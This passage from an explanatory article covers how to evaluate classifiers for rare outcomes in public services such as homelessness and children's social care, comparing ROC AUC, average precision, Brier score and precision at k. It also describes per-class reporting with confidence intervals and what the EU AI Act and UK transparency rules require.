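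The theorem shows that rarity alone does not make average precision the better score. But the choice of score matters more when the outcome is rare. In the two cohorts above, ROC AUC and average precision nearly agree at 50% prevalence and are far apart at 5%. So someone evaluating a model for a rare outcome has more reason to decide which errors matter.

### Groups with different prevalence

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. When groups differ in prevalence, members of the high-prevalence group tend to have higher scores, so they fill the top. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem covers a model that is calibrated for the low-prevalence group. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the mistake that would raise average precision most if corrected almost certainly involves two people from the high-prevalence group.

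The researchers tested the effect on artificial data with two groups of equal size, one with 5% prevalence and one with 1%. The starting scores had an overall ROC AUC of about 0.85. The researchers then simulated a team improving its model step by step, guided by either ROC AUC or average precision. One version had 200 people per group and 50 steps, each of which fixed the single mistake that raised the chosen measure the most. A more realistic version had 100 people per group and 25 steps. Each step tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking, none of which moved anyone more than three places, and kept the best. They repeated both versions on 20 random data sets.

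Using ROC AUC as the guide improved ranking at about the same rate in both groups. Using average precision favoured the group with 5% prevalence in both versions, and in the reshuffling version, ROC AUC fell for the group with 1% prevalence.

These groups are tiny. At 1% prevalence, a group of 100 has about one positive, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. On four real data sets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital records, choosing models by average precision favoured the high-prevalence group more than choosing by ROC AUC did when prevalence differed more between groups. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence.

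Suppose 5% of single adults and 1% of parents in a shelter system become chronically homeless. A team that picks its model by overall average precision may pick one that is worse at identifying which parents will become chronically homeless. The team would see this if it calculated ROC AUC within each group.

### True negatives and the Brier score

Medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They raise a different objection, that F1 and the precision-recall curve don't directly account for true negatives, the people the model correctly doesn't flag. True negatives matter in medicine because they spare healthy patients an operation, and in child protection because they spare families an investigation.

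Suppose, as an extreme case, that the shelter system adds 9,000 people to the test data, none of whom become chronically homeless and all of whom the model ranks at the very bottom. Average precision does not change, but ROC AUC rises from about 0.96 to above 0.99. Van Calster and colleagues would say that recognising those people counts as good discrimination. A shelter manager could reply that nobody needed a model to rule them out. Both are right about their own setting, and the example is a reason to check who is in the test data before being impressed by a ROC AUC.

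The objection that F1 ignores true negatives is weaker when comparing two models on the same test data at a fixed cut-off. The number of true negatives is then the number of non-members minus the false alarms, so F1 accounts for them indirectly. The remaining objection is that F1 and average precision weigh false alarms and missed cases in proportions that nobody chose.

Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when the outcome is rare. They also say that no AUROC value can show that a model is useful, because AUROC doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. Average precision, in their view, mixes ranking ability with an unstated judgement about how serious the errors are. They apply two tests to 32 measures. The first is whether a measure either sticks to statistical performance or properly weighs the seriousness of errors. The second is whether it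 is proper, meaning that no other set of probabilities scores better on average than the true ones. F1 is the only measure that fails both.

ROC AUC and average precision use only the order of a model's scores, so they don't show whether its probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both measures unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

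The Brier score does reflect such errors. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for people who had the outcome and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. On the ten-person list it is 0.141. Dividing every score by 100 raises it to 0.199, which is worse than the 0.160 from giving everyone a probability of 0.20.

Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score because it reflects the cost of the errors a model causes when it is used to make decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, so that the best cut-off is c. If a client with a predicted probability of 0.3 becomes chronically homeless, any service with a cut-off above 0.3 misses this client, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, that cost is 0.7² / 2, which is half the client's contribution to the Brier score. The same holds for clients who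 do not become chronically homeless, so the Brier score is twice the average cost of the model's errors over all values of c. Log loss, another proper score, averages the same costs but gives extra weight to values of c near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

Averaging over all ratios includes many that are absurd. Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for this in 2017, since no clinician would use most of the cut-offs it covers. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range. A shelter that considers a miss between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm would average over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20.

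Rare outcomes also make the Brier score look small. A model that predicts the prevalence π for everyone has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.0475 at 5% prevalence and 0.0099 at 1%. A score of 0.04 at 5% prevalence is therefore only a modest improvement on that baseline. As with average precision, the baseline has to be reported with the score.

### When the service can see only k people

The case for proper scores assumes that the service can decide about each person separately. When it has only k places, the order of the scores is all that matters. Flores and colleagues accept this, and sort the scores by the type of decision:

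| | Each person decided separately | Only k places |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or k known | Net benefit (the value of cases found minus the cost of false alarms) | Precision at k, recall at k |
| Cut-off or k uncertain | Brier score, log loss | ROC AUC, average precision |

Two more invented models, each ranking ten clients with two chronic cases among them, show how much k matters:

| Model | Ranks of the chronic clients | ROC AUC | Average precision | Found if k = 2 | Found if k = 4 |
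|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 | 2 |

D's ROC AUC is no better than chance. But a service with two places would do better with D, as average precision suggests, while a service with four would do better with E. Limited caseloads are therefore a reason to use average precision only when the number of places, k, is small and not yet fixed. Once the service knows k, it can compare the models directly by precision at k, which ignores the part of the list that no caseworker will reach.

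McDermott and colleagues add that if the service owes each group a fair share of the places, it should look at the top of the ranking within each group. This is because the top of the overall list may contain few people from low-prevalence groups.

### Machine learning in English children's social care

In September 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, published a study in which Clayton, Sanders and colleagues tested 24 models and judged them by average precision. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) summarises the study. Four local authorities supplied their records, and practitioners in each chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether a family would be referred to statutory services within 12 months of finishing early help, the support offered before those services step in. Others concerned whether a case would escalate to a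 child protection plan or to the child entering care.

According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, the data covered three to seven years, and the team built up to four versions of each model. They used these versions to test whether text from social workers' reports helped and how well the models performed when trained only on earlier data. Adding the text improved some models and worsened others.

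Seven of the eight outcomes had a prevalence between 2% and 7%, and the other had a prevalence of 17%. The researchers decided beforehand to count a model as a success if its average precision was above 0.65, which they described as lower than they would want for actual use. None of the 24 models reached it. Ten had a ROC AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because it reflected the models' success with children who were not at risk.

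On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. At a prevalence of 5%, that would mean the following for 1,000 children:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not at risk | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Flagging children at random would be right one time in 20, so these models did better than chance. But they flagged only half as many children as were at risk. A lower cut-off would have found more of them, with more false alarms. Average precision is useful here because it covers every cut-off, and its low value shows that no cut-off would have made the models perform well.

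Using the same bar of 0.65 for all eight outcomes is open to criticism, because 0.65 is almost four times the baseline at 17% prevalence and more than 30 times the baseline at 2%. The model in the two-cohort example, which had a ROC AUC of 0.934, would have missed the bar at 5% prevalence and easily cleared it at 50%. Missing the bar is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model ranks children badly.

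The ROC AUCs are better evidence because they do not depend on prevalence. In 14 of the 24 models, a randomly chosen child at risk scored higher than a randomly chosen child not at risk at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Calling the other ten an "easy win" is also slightly unfair, because a large number of children not at risk cannot by itself raise ROC AUC above 0.5, although a large group who are easy to rule out can.

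Later accounts misreported the study's 65% bar. Community Care described it as precision, and the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a summary of a workshop at which Sanders spoke, described it as accuracy. For seven of the eight outcomes, a rule that flagged nobody would have been at least 93% accurate, so it would have cleared a 65% accuracy bar. The Oxford summary also reports Sanders as saying that none of the models showed systematic bias beyond any already in the data.

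Sanders told Community Care that anyone who says such models work must now publish how effective they are. The Association of Directors of Children's Services pointed out that the study had not examined whether machine learning could ever work in this field.

Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, an analytics firm that had built a profiling system for the London borough of Hackney, replied in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes for children*. His main argument is that the study used only social care records and left out school attendance, exclusions, youth offending and the wider family. That is a reasonable explanation for weak models, and the study could not test it. Shafiq adds that one Xantura model, which predicts which child protection cases will lead to a child entering care in the next six to 12 months, is accurate more than 80% of the time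 and identifies 77% of cases.

Shafiq concedes that the two sets of models can't be compared directly because they predict different outcomes. The article also treats 0.65 as the minimum for both the share of predictions that are right and the share of cases found, though the study set it for average precision. "Accurate more than 80% of the time" could mean precision or accuracy. If it means accuracy, a rule that flagged nobody might do as well.

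Even if it means precision, the figure depends on the starting population. Children already on protection plans are probably far more likely to enter care than children just reported to the council. Suppose 20% of those on plans do. Precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.77 then imply a false positive rate of about 0.05. At 5% prevalence, which is closer to that of most What Works outcomes, the same recall and false positive rate would give precision of about 0.46. That would still be slightly better than the What Works average, with nearly four times the recall. Shafiq's article gives neither the prevalence nor the number of cases behind the figures.

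## What to put in the per-class table

Shafiq's claim that a model finds 77% of cases would be easy to check if it came with four counts: how many children were in the test, how many of them entered care, how many the model flagged, and how many of those flags were right. An evaluation of a rare outcome should give these counts for every class. The tables below show one way to do this, using invented numbers for a model that sorts 800 shelter clients into the three types of homelessness. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

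| Class | Support | Number the model puts there | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 640 | 641 | 602 | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Episodic | 120 | 111 | 72 | 0.65 (0.56–0.73) | 0.60 (0.51–0.68) | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) |
| Chronic | 40 | 48 | 24 | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.60 (0.45–0.74) | 0.55 (0.42–0.66) |
| Chronic, earlier shelter stays | 25 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 (0.42–0.73) | 0.84 (0.65–0.94) | 0.69 (0.55–0.80) |
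| Chronic, new to shelters | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 (0.09–0.53) | 0.20 (0.07–0.45) | 0.22 (0.08–0.47) |

The confusion matrix comes next, in full:

| True class | Predicted transitional | Predicted episodic | Predicted chronic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 602 | 28 | 10 | 640 |
| Episodic | 34 | 72 | 14 | 120 |
| Chronic | 5 | 11 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 641 | 111 | 48 | 800 |

Below the matrix go the facts that a reader needs to interpret it:

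| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test set | All 800 adults who entered a shelter from January to June 2023 and were not already chronically homeless |
| Outcome | The class each person fell into over the next 24 months, with the written definition of each class |
| Time of prediction | 30 days after entry, from records up to that day |
| Prevalence | Transitional 80%, episodic 15%, chronic 5% |
| Cut-off | Chronic if its probability is at least 0.20, otherwise the likelier of the other two classes |
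| How the team set it | Managers judged a miss four times as bad as a false alarm; the team checked calibration on people who entered from July to December 2020 |
| Training data | People who entered before July 2020 |
| Averages | Accuracy 0.87 (calling everyone transitional gives 0.80); macro precision 0.70; macro recall 0.71; macro F1 0.70 (mean of the class F1s); weighted F1 0.87 |
| Ranking, chronic against the rest | ROC AUC 0.93; average precision 0.55 (a random ranking gives about 0.06) |

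A column for accuracy by class would do more harm than good. If accuracy for the chronic class means the share of all 800 people whom the model correctly places inside or outside that class, it is 760/800, or 0.95, but a model that called nobody chronic would also score 0.95. If it means the share of chronic clients whom the model correctly identifies, it is the same as recall.

### Why the counts matter most

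A reader can compute every precision, recall, F1 and average above from the nine inner cells of the matrix, but can't recover the cells from the averages. A recall of 0.60 could be 24 of 40 clients or 3 of 5.

The cells also let readers answer questions that the evaluators did not ask. A manager who offers the same service to episodic and chronic clients can merge the two classes. The model puts 159 people in the merged class and 121 of them belong there, so precision is 0.76, and recall is 121/160, also 0.76. A reader who disagrees with how the evaluators weighted misses against false alarms can try another weighting. The model makes 16 misses and 24 false alarms on the chronic class. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model's weighted total is 88, compared with 160 for flagging nobody. If the two errors are equally bad, both totals are 40, so the model is no better than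 flagging nobody.

ROC AUC and average precision can't be calculated from the confusion matrix, because they need everyone's score. The matrix also describes only one cut-off, so a team that expects the cut-off to change should include a matrix for each of two or three plausible values.

The number of people the model puts in each class is the easiest column to leave out of the first table, and leaving it out can hide a lot. Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, tested models for Leicestershire County Council on records of young people assessed for Early Help. The council's decisions fell into three classes: Early Help support (33.1%), some other action (56.6%) and no action (10.3%). On 4,308 test records, the model for Early Help support had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.38.

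If the test records have the same mix as the whole dataset, about 1,430 of the 4,308 young people belong to the class. The model found about 1,180 of them with a precision of 0.38, so it must have flagged about 3,100 people, or 72% of everyone. Flagging everyone would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.33. Precision and recall alone suggest a sensitive model with too many false alarms, but a column reading "flagged: 3,100 of 4,308" would have shown the council that the model narrows the field very little.

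Lima Neto and colleagues built a separate model for each outcome because a single three-class model did worse. The model for "some action" also flagged about three quarters of the records, which means many young people must have had both flags. When each class has its own model, there is no single confusion matrix, so the team should print a two-by-two table for each model.

### How sure the numbers are

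The template's recall of 0.60 comes from finding 24 of 40 chronic clients, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different figure. If the model's true recall over all the clients it might ever see is r, the share found in a test with n chronic clients varies around r with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of r that is within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. A true recall of 0.40 is outside the interval because finding 24 of 40 would be 2.6 standard deviations too many, while 0.50 is inside it because 24 would be only 1.3 too many.

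Solving for r gives the two ends of the interval. With p for the observed share and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.60 and n = 40, the 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.74. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value.

The simpler formula taught in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same interval here (0.45 to 0.75), but it is unreliable when the counts are small or the share is close to 0 or 1, which is common with rare classes. If a model finds none of five cases, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the model could never find a case. The Wilson interval is 0 to 0.43.

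The same formula works for precision, with n as the number of people flagged. F1 needs an extra step because it is not a share of any one group. Let J be the number of correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags, false alarms and misses, so that F1 = 2J/(1 + J). The evaluator can compute a Wilson interval for J and convert both ends to F1 with that formula. For the chronic class, J is 24/64 and its interval is 0.27 to 0.50, which gives an F1 interval of 0.42 to 0.66.

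These intervals account only for chance variation in who was in the test. If the labels are wrong or the shelter's population has changed since the test, the error can be far larger than the interval.

#### When one person has several rows

The Wilson formula assumes that cases are independent, but rows from the same person are not. In the London, Ontario data, a client who stayed chronically homeless for a year contributed about twelve positive rows. Suppose a test set has 40 positive rows from only ten people, four each, and the model flags either all of a person's rows or none of them. The test set then has only ten independent positive cases. If the model finds six of the ten people, the interval for recall is 0.31 to 0.83, whereas treating all 40 rows as independent would give 0.45 to 0.74.

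The usual solution is to bootstrap by person. The evaluator draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many people as the original, and includes all of a person's rows each time that person is drawn. The evaluator then computes the scores, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each score as the ends of its interval.

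The bootstrap also suits scores that have no simple formula, such as macro F1 and average precision. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate an interval for every measure they reported for the ovarian cancer model ADNEX. Its ROC AUC was 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Few public services have that many positive cases, and the bootstrap cannot make up for having too few. If the model finds none of five cases, every resample also has a recall of zero, and the interval is 0 to 0 again.

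#### Planning the number of rare cases

To estimate a recall of about r to within plus or minus w, a test needs roughly 3.84 × r(1 − r)/w² members of the class. For a recall near 0.60, that is 92 cases for a margin of 0.10 and 369 for a margin of 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The number of people to follow up is the number of cases divided by the prevalence:

| Rare cases in the test | Interval if the model finds 60% | People to follow up at 5% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
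|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31–0.83 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 0.45–0.74 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 0.50–0.69 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 0.55–0.65 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Recall for a rare class depends only on the people in that class, so the estimate can be imprecise even when the test set is large. At 1% prevalence, a test set of 4,000 people contains only 40 cases. A service with too few cases can pool several years of entrants or combine its data with those of a neighbouring authority that uses the same definition. If neither is possible, it should publish the estimate with its wide interval. Broadening the definition of the class to get more cases would measure recall for a different class.

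#### When the model never predicts a class

If the model puts nobody in the chronic class, its precision is 0/0. The table should show "undefined (0 flagged)", because a zero would suggest that the model flagged people and was wrong every time. Recall is still defined, at 0 of 40, with an interval of 0 to 0.09. F1 is defined too, as twice the correct flags divided by support plus number flagged, which gives 0/40.

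The averages depend on how the team treats the undefined cell. Suppose precision is 0.90 for the transitional class, 0.60 for the episodic class and undefined for the chronic class. Macro precision is 0.50 if the chronic class counts as zero and 0.75 if the team leaves it out. Leaving it out gives the model a higher score for never predicting the class. By default, scikit-learn counts the class as zero and prints a warning, which readers of the report never see. The note under the table should state how the team handled the undefined cell.

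### Allegheny County: two recalls inside one class

In the template, the model finds 84% of the chronic clients who had used a shelter before and 20% of those who had not, so the overall recall of 60% is a poor estimate for either group. Differences this large occur in practice.

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) is the original paper on the eviction models mentioned earlier, which the team built with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county pays rent arrears for some tenants facing eviction. Tenants have to apply, and the county handles eligible applications roughly in the order they arrive, so some people lose their homes while they wait. In an average cohort, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had never asked for help.

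On each prediction date, the team included everyone who had an active eviction case from the past four months and was not currently homeless. The models predicted who would use homelessness services in the next 12 months, using about 7,000 features per person drawn from court, housing, health and social service records going back to 2012. The team looked at the 100 people with the highest scores because the county can help about 100 people a month. It trained more than 5,000 model variants and tested them on a series of later dates, excluding the pandemic's eviction moratorium from the averages.

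The team compared the models with simple rules. One rule ranked tenants by how recently they had been homeless. Another ranked them by how long ago a court had allowed the landlord to evict them, as a stand-in for the county's waiting list.

| Method | Precision at 100 | Lowest and highest | Recall at 100 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.14–0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16–0.34 |
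| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.14–0.29 | 0.22 | 0.17–0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.18 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16–0.29 |
| Most recently homeless first | 0.15 | 0.08–0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.30 |
| Longest wait since the eviction order | 0.03 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02–0.05 |

With about 75 future cases in a cohort, even a perfect list of 100 would have a precision of only 0.75. The random forest's precision of 0.20 is about a quarter of that. Each of its lists includes roughly five more future cases than a list from the rule based on recent homelessness, which needs no model. Chance alone would produce much of the wide spread across dates, since a list of 100 with 20 correct has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.29.

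Finding 20 of 75 people would be a recall of 0.27, but the reported recall is 0.22. The averages probably cover different sets of dates. A table of counts for each date would show whether they do.

Vajiac and colleagues then split the recall. Excluding the moratorium, the random forest found 55% of the people who became homeless again and 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. The paper describes one cohort, from January 2019, in enough detail to show what this means. It had 4,036 people, of whom 70 became homeless, and 37.1% of the 70 had been homeless before. Applying the two average recalls to that cohort gives approximate counts:

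| | In the cohort | Became homeless | Found in the top 100 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless before | 240 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Never homeless before | 3,800 | 44 | 2 | 42 |
| Everyone | 4,036 | 70 | 16 | 54 |

Picking 100 of the 4,036 at random would find about 2.5% of any group. For first-time homelessness, the model is hardly better than random selection, though its overall recall of 0.22 is about ten times better. People who have been homeless before are 6% of the cohort, and about one in nine of them becomes homeless again, compared with roughly one in 86 of the others. With only 100 places, a model that ranks by risk will fill most of them from that group.

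Whether ranking returning clients first is a fault depends on the county's goal. The ranking is correct if the goal is to reach the most future cases per 100 payments, but the model fails if the goal is to prevent people from becoming homeless for the first time. Using the model would also change who gets help, since more than 80% of the people in the September 2021 cohort who received assistance under the existing process had never been homeless. The county could not have seen that change from precision and recall at 100 alone. Vajiac and colleagues say they are exploring additional data and separate models for the two groups.

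In September 2022 the team also ran the model on live data without acting on its list. Of the 100 people listed, 22 used homelessness services in the following year, close to the 20% from the historical tests. The interval is 15% to 31%, which suggests that the historical tests did not greatly overstate precision but does not show that the model beats the simple rule, whose precision was 15%. Twelve of the 100 had received rental assistance through the ordinary process. If the payments kept some of them housed, the model's true precision is a little higher than 22%.

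Other services can split the rare class in the same way. For example, a child-protection agency can split it by earlier contact with the family, and an employment service can split it by whether the person had an earlier long spell out of work.

### Demographic groups and small cells

Vajiac and colleagues also compared recall by race and gender. Black residents are 14% of the county's population but about 60% of the people in the test cohorts who became homeless, so the team wanted recall to be at least as high for Black tenants as for white tenants. The ratio of Black to white recall averaged 1.34 for the random forest and 1.14 for logistic regression. The ratios of women's to men's recall were 0.90 and 0.87, which the team describes as slightly under-serving women.

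In the January 2019 cohort, about 43 of the people who became homeless were women and 27 were men. If the model found nine of the women and six of the men, the ratio of women's recall to men's would be 0.94. Finding one more woman would raise it to 1.05. A ratio like 0.90 is worth reporting as an average over many dates, but on a single date chance alone could put it above or below 1. Each group therefore needs its own row with support, number found and an interval.

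A test that finds no statistically significant difference between groups does not show that there is none. In the Leicestershire study, the model for Early Help support missed 19% of the girls who needed it and 16% of the boys, and the miss rate ranged from 13% to 22% across five bands of neighbourhood deprivation. Lima Neto and colleagues found no significant difference between girls and boys, or between most of the bands, and concluded that the model is not biased on these features.

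A third gender category was left out of the test because it made up only 0.4% of the data. Its miss rate was 33%. The test set would have about 17 people in that category, perhaps six of whom needed support, so the 33% probably means that two of those six were missed. The interval for that rate is 10% to 70%.

This arithmetic is also a privacy problem, because a reader can work back to "two of six" from only a percentage and a group's share of the data. In a small town, a table showing that two women over 60 became chronically homeless may let a neighbour or shelter worker recognise them and learn that the model had flagged one of them. Statistical offices often hide counts below five or ten for this reason. If the totals remain, a reader can recover a single hidden cell by subtraction, so the publisher has to hide a second cell too, and remove any percentage that reveals the count.

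Hiding small cells works against the purpose of the breakdown, since models often perform worst on the smallest groups. Pooling several years of data usually helps more than merging groups that have little in common. The agency can also give its auditors the full table and publish a coarser one.

Each extra split makes the estimates less precise and weakens privacy. Dividing the template's 40 chronic clients by gender and by earlier shelter use leaves about ten per cell. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) warn that discrimination can go unnoticed when evaluators check gender and ethnicity separately but never in combination. They also note that keeping all the combinations in proportion when dividing the data requires a very large dataset. A team with 40 cases has to choose two or three splits before seeing the results and explain why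 it chose them.

### What authors report now

Published evaluations often report much less than this template requires. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, screened 5,393 records and found 37 empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's social care. Most of the models came with limited information on their development or error rates, and the studies rarely examined bias or harm from false positives. Many studies nonetheless forecast rapid expansion using linked datasets. *A systematic review of sophisticated predictive and prescriptive analytics in child welfare* (2024) also found inconsistent reporting and suggested that the field may need a uniform protocol.

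A study can omit error rates because the model did badly or because nobody asked for them. Official rules could remove the second reason by requiring studies to report them.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for deciding who gets public services. The central duty, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use must declare the level and the metrics. Under the Commission's *Article 13* text, the instructions must also cover known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people.

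The provider must also keep a technical file, which covers much of the template. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file describes the test data and their main characteristics, the metrics and why they suit the system, and the accuracy for specific groups. It includes dated and signed test reports.

But the Act prescribes neither a metric nor a minimum. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does its intended job, not the share of correct predictions. They expect the measurement standard that European standards bodies are drafting to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. The Act explicitly calls for separate figures by group of people, but not by outcome class or type of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should extend to metrics, because a combined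 score hides the judgements built into it.

A provider could therefore formally state a level and a metric by declaring that a shelter model is 93% accurate. But it would struggle to meet the duty to justify that metric, because a rule that flags nobody can be just as accurate.

It is not always clear which tools the duties cover. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies systems that rank applicants for social housing or allocate home-care hours as high-risk, but not systems that only identify people in need of preventive care, provided nobody uses the output to prioritise or exclude people. By that test, a list of 100 tenants who would be first in line for rental assistance looks high-risk. A flag that leads only to a conversation with a case manager is harder to classify, especially if that conversation is the usual route to scarce housing.

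These duties were due to apply to public-service systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply.

In the United Kingdom, public bodies publish descriptions of the tools they use in decisions about the public, following a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template gained a "model performance" field in 2022, which the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) describes as an opportunity for teams to set out the metrics they use. A team could fill this field with a confusion matrix or a single accuracy figure.

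Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), central government departments and many of their agencies must now publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or show how they plan to. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out plans to finish publishing those records and extend the standard to more public bodies. English councils, which run children's social care and homelessness services, can use the standard voluntarily.

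Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated system, test its data for bias, monitor its results, and publish information on how effective it is. The directive does not specify precision, recall or any other score. It also does not apply to cities, so it does not cover London's shelter model.

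## Comparing models on the same rare class

A per-class table describes one model. An agency usually has several to choose from, such as a neural network, a logistic regression and a rule that staff can run in a spreadsheet. Their tables are comparable only if the evaluators produced them in the same way:

1. Score the same test people with every model, using records up to the same day.
2. Use one label, with one written definition and one look-ahead window.
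3. Set every cut-off on validation data by the same rule, such as a cost ratio or a monthly caseload.
4. Also compare the models when each flags the same number of people.
5. Put simple baselines, and current practice where the records allow, through the same steps.
6. Report an interval for the difference between models as well as one for each model.

Step 4 separates how well a model ranks people from where the team set the cut-off. As the shelter example on cut-offs showed, the same model can have very different precision and recall at two cut-offs, even though it ranks people the same way.

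When models flag the same number of people, precision, recall, F1 and accuracy all rank them in the same order. Suppose every model flags k of N people, and S people belong to the class. Then precision is TP/k, recall is TP/S, F1 is 2TP/(k + S), and accuracy is (N − S − k + 2TP)/N, where TP is the number of true positives. Only TP differs between models, and all four scores rise with it. If one model has higher precision and another has higher recall, they flagged different numbers of people.

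### Baselines

Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, list common faults in machine learning comparisons, including relying on a single, poorly chosen baseline and tuning a baseline badly. For a shelter, the obvious baselines are the number of nights a client has slept there recently and whether the client already meets the definition of chronic homelessness.

A simple rule should be tuned as carefully as the model it is compared with. John and Messier searched the Calgary records for rules and varied the weight the search gave to recall. Precision fell from 0.86 to 0.53 as recall rose from 0.20 to 0.86, so a team can adjust a rule to produce a list as long as the model's. Rules built from counts of nights, bans and counselling sessions had a precision of 0.626 and a recall of 0.683. Adding staff notes about violence, overdose and addiction barely changed these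 figures, to 0.625 and 0.679.

Current practice is harder to score because the people caseworkers chose received help. If the help worked, some of them never had the outcome and so look like false alarms, which makes the caseworkers' choices seem worse than they were.

### Intervals for the difference

Suppose models G and H are tested on the same 100 chronic clients, and G finds 60 while H finds 70. Whether the difference in recall is statistically significant depends on how often the two models find the same people. Their separate 95% intervals for recall, 0.50 to 0.69 and 0.60 to 0.78, overlap, but that doesn't rule out a significant difference.

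| | Both find | Only G finds | Only H finds | Neither finds | Difference in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly agree | 56 | 4 | 14 | 26 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Models often disagree | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

Clients whom both models find, or both miss, contribute nothing to the difference. With b clients found only by G, c found only by H, and n in the class, the interval is approximately

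(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

Readers can't calculate a paired interval from the two models' recalls alone, so the evaluators should publish the four counts in the table.

Comparing models on F1 or average precision requires a paired bootstrap. *MedSNIP* (2026), which tests systems that check medical claims, used 10,000 resamples and scored both systems on the same ones. It drew test items from the same source together, as a shelter evaluation should do with all of a person's rows. Errors that both systems make cancel out, which tends to narrow the interval around the difference. Even so, only 17 of the 42 differences in *MedSNIP*'s main comparison had an interval that excluded zero.

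With very few rare cases, bootstrap intervals become erratic. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding the same small number of imaginary cases to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling. If a model finds none of five cases, an ordinary bootstrap gives a recall interval of 0 to 0, which this method also avoids.

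### Pooling counts over folds

Teams with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the people into, say, ten groups called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. They then have to combine ten results. Forman and Scholz give a real example with four folds, in which a text classifier looks for 15 documents among 1,504:

| Fold | Cases | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
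|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the folds | | | | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Pooled counts | 15 | 14 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

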